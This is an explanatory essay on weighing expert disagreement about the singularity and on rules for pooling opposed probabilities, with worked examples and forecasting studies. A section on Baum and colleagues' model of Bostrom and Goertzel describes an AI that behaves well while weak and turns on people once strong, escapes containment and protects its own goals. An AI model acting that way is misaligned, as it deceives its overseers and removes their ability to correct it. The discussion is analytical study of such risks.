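An expert in Goldman's strong sense knows unusually many truths about a field's main questions and can use that knowledge to answer new ones. An expert in his weaker sense may only know the evidence and how others interpret it. Many people are experts on the singularity in the weaker sense, but nobody has yet shown that they are experts in the strong sense. Several professions do have real knowledge of parts of the question.

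| Part of the question | Who knows most about it | What they usually know less about |
|---|---|---|
| Can current methods reach human level? | Machine-learning researchers | How new technology spreads through an economy |
| Are ideas getting harder to find? | Economists | What the next AI models will be able to do |
| Do rivals ever give up a powerful technology? | Historians and political scientists | Whether AI differs technically from earlier cases |
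| Could a machine have general intelligence? | Philosophers and cognitive scientists | How long it would take to build one |
| How should the evidence become a probability? | Forecasters | The technical details |

Levy discusses "epistemic trespassing", in which experts make confident judgements about fields outside their own, and he considers such judgements unreliable. Anyone who forecasts the singularity has to trespass to some extent. Predicting whether AI will transform the economy by 2035, for example, requires judgements about both machine learning and economics, so machine-learning researchers and economists both have to go outside their own field. We should therefore trust an expert's reasons about their own part of the question more than their overall forecast. Which profession we trust may matter less than it seems, since experts from different professions on the Forecasting Research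 Institute's panel gave similar forecasts.

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute is largely not technical. Nobody has built AGI, so even someone who knows today's systems in detail can't be certain what it will be like. In their view, people disagree mainly because they hold different beliefs about history and how technology changes, and engineers have no special authority on either. They would like philosophers, political theorists and historians of technology to play a larger part in the debate, though they also blame academics for neglecting it.

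Fisher and Severini's case is strong against people who claim certainty. But they accept that the public has good reason to defer to experts on highly technical questions, such as whether computing power will run short or current methods will stop improving. Someone's answers to those questions largely determine whether they expect AGI in 2030 or 2060. The median date on Metaculus also moved decades earlier as language models improved, which we would not expect if the dispute were mainly about the philosophy of history. Technical experts therefore deserve more weight on near dates than on whether the singularity is inevitable.

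### When to pick a side

The best reason to side with one expert is an identifiable error in the other's argument. Abram argued that it would be an odd coincidence if AI stopped improving at about human level. He pointed out that OpenAI's models had gone from writing like an elementary school child in 2018 to writing like an undergraduate in 2023. Tsvi replied that these models learned mostly from text that people had written, so it would be no coincidence if they levelled off near human ability. Abram agreed that this defeated his argument as he had written it, so an outsider can safely side with Tsvi on this point.

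But a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Abram still expected rapid progress because companies had begun to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which doesn't depend on human examples in the same way. Tsvi also suspects that people who are confident of AGI soon assume, without saying so, that AI will soon succeed at truly novel tasks because it keeps succeeding at new kinds of task. One of his reasons for doubt was AI's poor performance on novel and creative tasks. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have weakened that reason, but not his observation that models need far more data than people do.

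Someone who finds an error in one argument should drop that argument and keep the rest of the evidence. Suppose a person gives AGI by 2040 an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, and one argument had multiplied their odds by four. If that argument fails, they should return to even odds, or 50%, and adopt a sceptic's 20% only if they have a further reason to.

We easily imagine errors in arguments whose conclusions we dislike, so an error is a better reason to side with one expert if people who don't share our view can see it too. Armstrong and Sotala, for instance, accepted Grace's correction of their study. A reader can also accept Guerzhoy's criticism of the proof that human-like AI is intractable without expecting AGI soon. Siding with one expert is also reasonable when the other's forecast contradicts itself or depends on a date that has already passed.

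Many disagreements are between experts who have all reasoned carefully. Economists and AI researchers, for example, can disagree about whether AI will add research effort faster than ideas get harder to find, because nobody has measured the balance between the two well enough to settle the question. An outsider with no better evidence has little reason to adopt one expert's probability and ignore the others.

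## How are opposed probabilities combined into one?

An outsider who gives both camps some weight has to combine their probabilities into one figure. Combining them by a fixed rule is called pooling, and the two most common rules are the average and the geometric mean of odds. Their results are similar when people roughly agree, but very different when someone is nearly certain, as people who call the singularity inevitable or impossible are. Each rule is correct under particular assumptions about where the opinions came from, so the choice between them depends on why the experts disagree.

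### 99% against 5%

The linear pool is a weighted average. With weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

Suppose one expert gives superhuman AI a 99% chance of arriving by 2050 and another gives it 5%. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 52%.

The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability into odds, then multiplies them and takes the square root (for two people):

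o = √(o₁ × o₂)

The geometric mean of odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 19 is √(99/19), or about 2.28 to 1, which is a probability of about 70%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. On that scale, 99% is about as far from 99.9% as it is from 91%, so small changes near certainty affect the result strongly, while they hardly affect a simple average of the probabilities.

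| First expert | Second expert | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 52% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 52% | 88% |
| 99.99% | 5% | 52% | 96% |
| 100% | 5% | 52.5% | 100% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 12% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | Undefined |

An expert who says 99.9% allows a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a tenth of what an expert who says 99% allows. A good rule should reflect that difference if evidence justifies it. But hardly anyone can tell the two apart in practice, because checking would take thousands of such forecasts. In the singularity dispute, the extra 0.9 points may be little more than emphasis, yet they raise the geometric result by 18 points.

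### Why nobody should say 0% or 100%

A probability of 100% corresponds to infinite odds, so under the geometric rule one person who is certain fixes the result at 100%, even if a thousand others say 5%. If somebody else says 0%, the rule multiplies infinity by zero, which is undefined. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, point out that a program that returns 50% in this case is following a convention, not the rule. Averaging still gives a result, but it treats two people who can't both be right as if neither had any reason to be certain.

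Certainty also prevents learning. New evidence multiplies a person's odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Someone who gives human-level AI a probability of zero should, by the rules of probability, keep it at zero even after seeing one. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people never to assign 0 or 1 to anything except what logic alone proves or rules out. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley would have given a tiny probability even to the moon being made of green cheese, so that samples brought back by astronauts could change his mind.

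Taken literally, the inevitability and impossibility claims both break this rule. Even a mathematical proof would not fully justify breaking it, because proofs can contain mistakes or prove something slightly different from what people wanted to prove. That happened to the theorem about Dr Ingenia, the imaginary engineer whose task was supposed to be intractable.

Analysts who receive forecasts of 0% or 100% often replace them. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, changed them to 1% and 99%. This may do little harm on everyday questions, but here the analyst's choice could determine the answer. Replacing the first expert's 100% with 99%, 99.9% or 99.99% gives a pooled figure of 70%, 88% or 96%. The analyst could also look at how often people who feel certain are right, which was 80% of the time in the 1960 spelling experiment that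 Nielsen cited. If the expert's 100% counts as 80%, the geometric result is only 31%. Spelling is a poor guide to AI, as is any other cap that an analyst picks for convenience.

### Why do the experts disagree?

The average is correct when exactly one of the opinions applies and we don't know which. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, someone asks a question about Cambridge without saying whether they mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and the person is equally likely to mean either, the overall probability is 55%. A forecaster who divides their credence between an easy and a hard hypothesis reasons the same way, assuming that either the optimist or the sceptic understands how AI progress works but having no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the average for a person who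 knows nothing about a subject and can't tell which of two experts to trust. If one expert says 10% and the other 1%, that person should say 5.5%, while the geometric rule would give about 3.2%.

According to Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, geometric pooling suits people who have the same information but interpret it differently. Its main attraction is that it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after they pool. Suppose both experts see evidence that is five times as likely if superhuman AI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't. The optimist moves from 99% to 99.8% and the sceptic from 5% to 21%. The geometric rule gives 92% whether they pool before or after updating.

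The average is 84% if they pool their probabilities before updating on the evidence, and 60% if they update first. The problem with the 60% is that it leaves the weights unchanged. The evidence was about four times as likely on the optimist's view as on the sceptic's, so we should now trust the optimist more. Raising the optimist's weight from 50% to 81% makes the update-first average 84% as well. Averaging is therefore consistent only if we keep revising the weights as predictions succeed or fail.

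The geometric rule is also inconsistent, because its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the optimist gives 0.9% to "after 2050" and 0.1% to "never", while the sceptic gives them 5% and 90%. If we pool all three outcomes and rescale the results to total 100%, the probability of "by 2050" rises from 70% to 81%, although neither expert has changed their mind about 2050. The average is 52% either way. People who think superhuman AI is very difficult and people who think it is impossible disagree about how to split the probability between "later" and "never", so anyone who uses the geometric rule should state which outcomes they pooled.

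People who start from even odds and have separate evidence should multiply their odds without taking a root, as in the illustration of Aumann's theorem. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) call this multiplicative pooling in *Jeffrey Pooling*. For our two experts, it gives a combined probability of 84%.

Forecasters of superhuman AI fit none of these descriptions exactly. They read many of the same papers and benchmark results, though staff at AI companies also see private data. But when one person says 99% and another says 5%, they probably disagree more about which theory of progress is right than about how strong the evidence is under a shared theory. So the average seems the better default for the most extreme disagreements. The geometric mean suits people who use similar models with somewhat different inputs better.

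### Extremizing

Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, find separate evidence and both arrive at 80%. The average and the geometric mean both give 80%, but someone who had all the evidence would say 94%. Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled probability further from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power γ:

o = (√(o₁ × o₂))^γ

If γ is 1, this is the ordinary geometric mean. If it is 2, it is the same as multiplying two people's odds.

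Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a rule of this kind on geopolitical forecasts from more than 1,300 people. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, the best value of γ in their data was between 1.161 and 3.921. Those two values change our experts' pooled 70% to 72% and 96%. The choice of γ can therefore matter more than the choice between the average and the geometric mean.

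*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows mathematically that extremizing a pooled forecast, or making it more extreme, usually helps in small amounts when some forecasters know more than others, though this isn't guaranteed. The more information the forecasters share, the less extremizing is needed. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that it is sometimes better to make the pooled forecast less extreme. Forecasters of AGI share a lot of information and often influence one another, so the case for extremizing their forecasts is weak.

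For AGI, 50% is also the wrong starting point. Suppose two forecasters begin with Davidson's central estimate of a 2.6% chance of AGI within ten years, and separate evidence moves each of them to 10%. Extremizing with γ = 2 would take the pooled figure down to 1.2%. But both pieces of evidence made AGI more likely, so together they should raise the probability above 10%. Tammet and colleagues give the correct formula, which removes the starting probability π that would otherwise count twice:

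o = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

The result is 32%. The same two opinions can therefore combine to give 1% or 32%, depending on what the forecasters believed before they looked at the evidence, which published surveys rarely include.

### Weights from past performance

Equal weights make sense for people we consider equally good judges. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for cases where some experts are better than others. The experts answer "seed" questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows or will soon know the answers. Those who answer well get more weight on the question of interest, and those who do badly may get none.

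The weights can change the average a great deal. In our example, it rises to 75.5% if the optimist gets three times the sceptic's weight, and falls to 28.5% if the sceptic gets three times the optimist's.

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) report in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that weighting by performance has beaten equal weighting in earlier studies. But the experts in those studies estimated quantities, such as a future price, rather than the probability of an event. Events need many more seed questions, because one yes-or-no outcome reveals little about whether 70% was a good forecast. For AGI, the best available seed questions concern benchmark scores and mathematics competitions. AI experts did better than superforecasters on four such questions in the 2022 tournament, but the four amounted to almost a single test. Sarma and colleagues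 conclude that there is no empirical basis for deciding how to weight knowledge of AI against skill at forecasting.

### Treating an opinion as evidence

A more thorough method is to treat each opinion as data. The forecaster estimates how likely the person who holds it would be to say "99%" if superhuman AI were coming by 2050, and how likely if it weren't. The forecaster then multiplies their own odds by the ratio of the first estimate to the second.

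Suppose the forecaster starts at 20%, and a lifelong enthusiast says 99%. If the enthusiast would say this 90% of the time when AI is coming and 80% of the time when it isn't, the forecaster should move only to 22%. Now suppose a cautious researcher also says 99%, and would say this 50% of the time when AI is coming but only 5% of the time when it isn't. The forecaster should then move from 20% to 71%, because the researcher's opinion is much stronger evidence than the enthusiast's.

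This method can handle an expert who claims to be 100% certain, because the forecaster considers only how informative the claim is. It can also allow for experts who copy one another, as Goldman's ratio does. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes such Bayesian approaches as the ideal but says people use them less than simple pools because the likelihoods are hard to specify. For AGI, the likelihoods are guesses, since nobody has watched an expert forecast many AGIs. Even rough guesses can be useful, because making them requires the forecaster to explain why one person's confidence should count for more than another's.

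### Which rules have worked best?

Experiments usually compare pooling rules by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The 2022 study by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by the research branch of US intelligence. Its geopolitical questions stayed open for at most 180 days. One, posed in September 2011, was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months. Averaging the forecasts of untrained people a month before the answer was known improved their scores by about 0.05. Cancelling out random errors added 0.07, but 0.02 was lost, mainly because averages tend to be too close to 50%. Averaging on a stretched scale similar to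 log-odds removed most of that bias.

A more complicated Bayesian rule, which is designed to separate random error from differences in knowledge, did best overall. But it did worse than the stretched average when nearly all the forecasters worked in the same team, because it counted some of their random errors as private knowledge. The same could easily happen with forecasters of AGI, who read much of the same material.

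Hanea and colleagues compared many sets of weights on three collections of forecasts, including one about whether social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. They based the weights on signs of good judgement, such as the quality of people's reasoning and their willingness to change their minds, rather than on seed questions. Most of the methods beat the simple average and the median, though most were about as accurate as each other.

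Researchers have lately run similar tests on forecasts by AI systems. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), ten forecasts by an AI system on each of 1,610 questions produced these scores:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Average | 0.1140 |
| Average without the most extreme forecasts | 0.1142 |
| Median | 0.1138 |

Pooling helped about ten times as much as the choice between these pooling rules did.

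In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker AI forecasters could together match a stronger one. They divided 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions in common. In 11 of the groups, a weighted average of some weaker pair, with weights learned from separate data, matched or beat the best single forecaster. Groups had about 70 pairs on average, so luck may have helped some of the winning pairs. Adding more forecasters did not consistently improve the results.

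These experiments are good evidence that pooling several opinions usually beats picking one at random. They are much weaker evidence about which rule to use for the singularity, because they come from short-range questions whose answers are now known. The rules also barely differ on moderate forecasts. For 20% and 60%, the average is 40% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 38%. The choice of rule matters most for extreme forecasts, but the Brier score barely distinguishes one extreme forecast from another. A wrong forecast of 99% scores 0.98, and a wrong forecast of 99.9% scores 0.998.

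### Bostrom, Goertzel and catastrophe

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, applied pooling to two people who have written about superintelligence for decades, Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. The question was how likely superintelligence is to cause a global catastrophe, not whether it will arrive. In their model, catastrophe requires six things:

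1. Self-improving AI of this kind is possible.
2. Somebody builds it, and it improves itself.
3. People fail to contain it.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing else deters it from acting dangerously.

The probability of catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities, as with Nielsen's steps. Baum and colleagues set the first, second and sixth to 1 for convenience, because they were studying a disagreement about the other three.

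Bostrom warns that an AI might behave well while weak and turn on people once it is strong enough, but Goertzel thinks a weaker AI would give itself away before it learned to deceive them. Bostrom also thinks human values are very hard to give to a machine, while Goertzel thinks they are only somewhat harder to learn than other concepts. Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, but Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values, which people might find acceptable.

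Baum and colleagues turned these positions into numbers and weighted them by how convincing they found each argument. Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied the figures.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| It doesn't develop safe goals itself | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

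Bostrom's positions alone give a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.51, and Goertzel's give 0.10. With the chosen weights, the averages for the three conditions are 0.51, 0.55 and 0.905, and their product is about 0.25. Equal weights give 0.26. The last two results are close only because the effects of favouring Goertzel on two conditions and Bostrom on the third nearly cancel out.

Pooling the conditions one by one also gives a different answer from pooling the conclusions. The simple average of the conclusions, 0.51 and 0.10, is 0.31, but Baum and colleagues got 0.26 by pooling each condition with equal weights. Their method allows Bostrom to be right about containment and Goertzel about values, while averaging the conclusions treats one of them as right about everything. Pooling each condition makes better use of the arguments if the three disputes are separate, but averaging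 the conclusions is better if they all come from one underlying disagreement about how AI minds work.

The model gives its first condition, that superintelligence is possible, a probability of 1, so it can't help anyone decide between the inevitability and impossibility claims. Baum and colleagues think the second condition, that somebody builds such an AI, is far from certain, so 0.25 is probably too high even as an estimate of catastrophe. Putting the first condition at 80% and the second at 50% would reduce it to 0.10. Baum and colleagues also warn that both men could be wrong, and that allowing for other positions could move the result almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The study is useful mainly as an example of how to divide a disagreement into parts and see which matter most.

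### Why settle on one number?

A middle figure can describe a world that nobody expects. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median dates for AI displacing humans were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Halfway between them is the year 2247, which neither median supports. Averaging the probabilities for each period avoids this problem, but the geometric rule may not. Suppose one expert gives 90% to "soon", 9% to "this century but later" and 1% to "after that", and another gives the same figures in reverse:

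| | Soon | Later this century | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Second expert | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Average | 45.5% | 9% | 45.5% |
| Geometric pool | 34% | 32% | 34% |

Both experts gave the middle period the same low probability, but geometric pooling makes it almost as likely as the other periods. A planner who used the pooled figures would prepare heavily for an outcome that both experts had nearly dismissed.

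An alternative to combining opinions is to report them separately. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* says that scientists disagree about when combining is justified, and that it may be better to report very different views separately. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) covers formal methods that philosophers have developed for keeping a range, called imprecise probabilities. For our two experts, the range would be 5% to 99%. That shows their disagreement but gives little guidance, and one more person with an extreme view could stretch it to almost 0–100%. A range that covers the middle half of a large panel's estimates is less sensitive to extreme views.

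Governments can also plan without agreeing on a probability. Sarma and colleagues advise them to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios rather than to optimise around a single estimate. They compare this with military planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one unlikely. They say planners should concentrate on plausible scenarios that would matter a great deal and have had too little preparation, and should favour measures that would be useful in several of them, such as training officials who can evaluate AI systems. Aggressive safety rules make sense mainly if AGI is close, while waiting to help workers adjust makes sense only if it is far off. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to state such assumptions and say what evidence would make them reconsider.

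This approach still relies partly on probabilities, because calling a scenario plausible implies that its probability isn't negligible, and money spent on one scenario isn't available for another. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that excessive precaution has drawbacks, including the loss of useful research, and that under the shortest forecasts many of their proposed preparations would not be ready in time.

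But planners often don't need an exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would save $50 billion if superhuman AI arrived by 2050. If planners care only about expected cost, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability is above 2%, so the expert who says 5% and the expert who says 99% should both support it. If it would save only $1.25 billion, the break-even probability is 80%. The experts would then disagree, but both pooled figures, 52% and 70%, are too low to justify the precaution. Choosing between the average and the geometric mean would change the decision only when the break-even probability is between those two figures.
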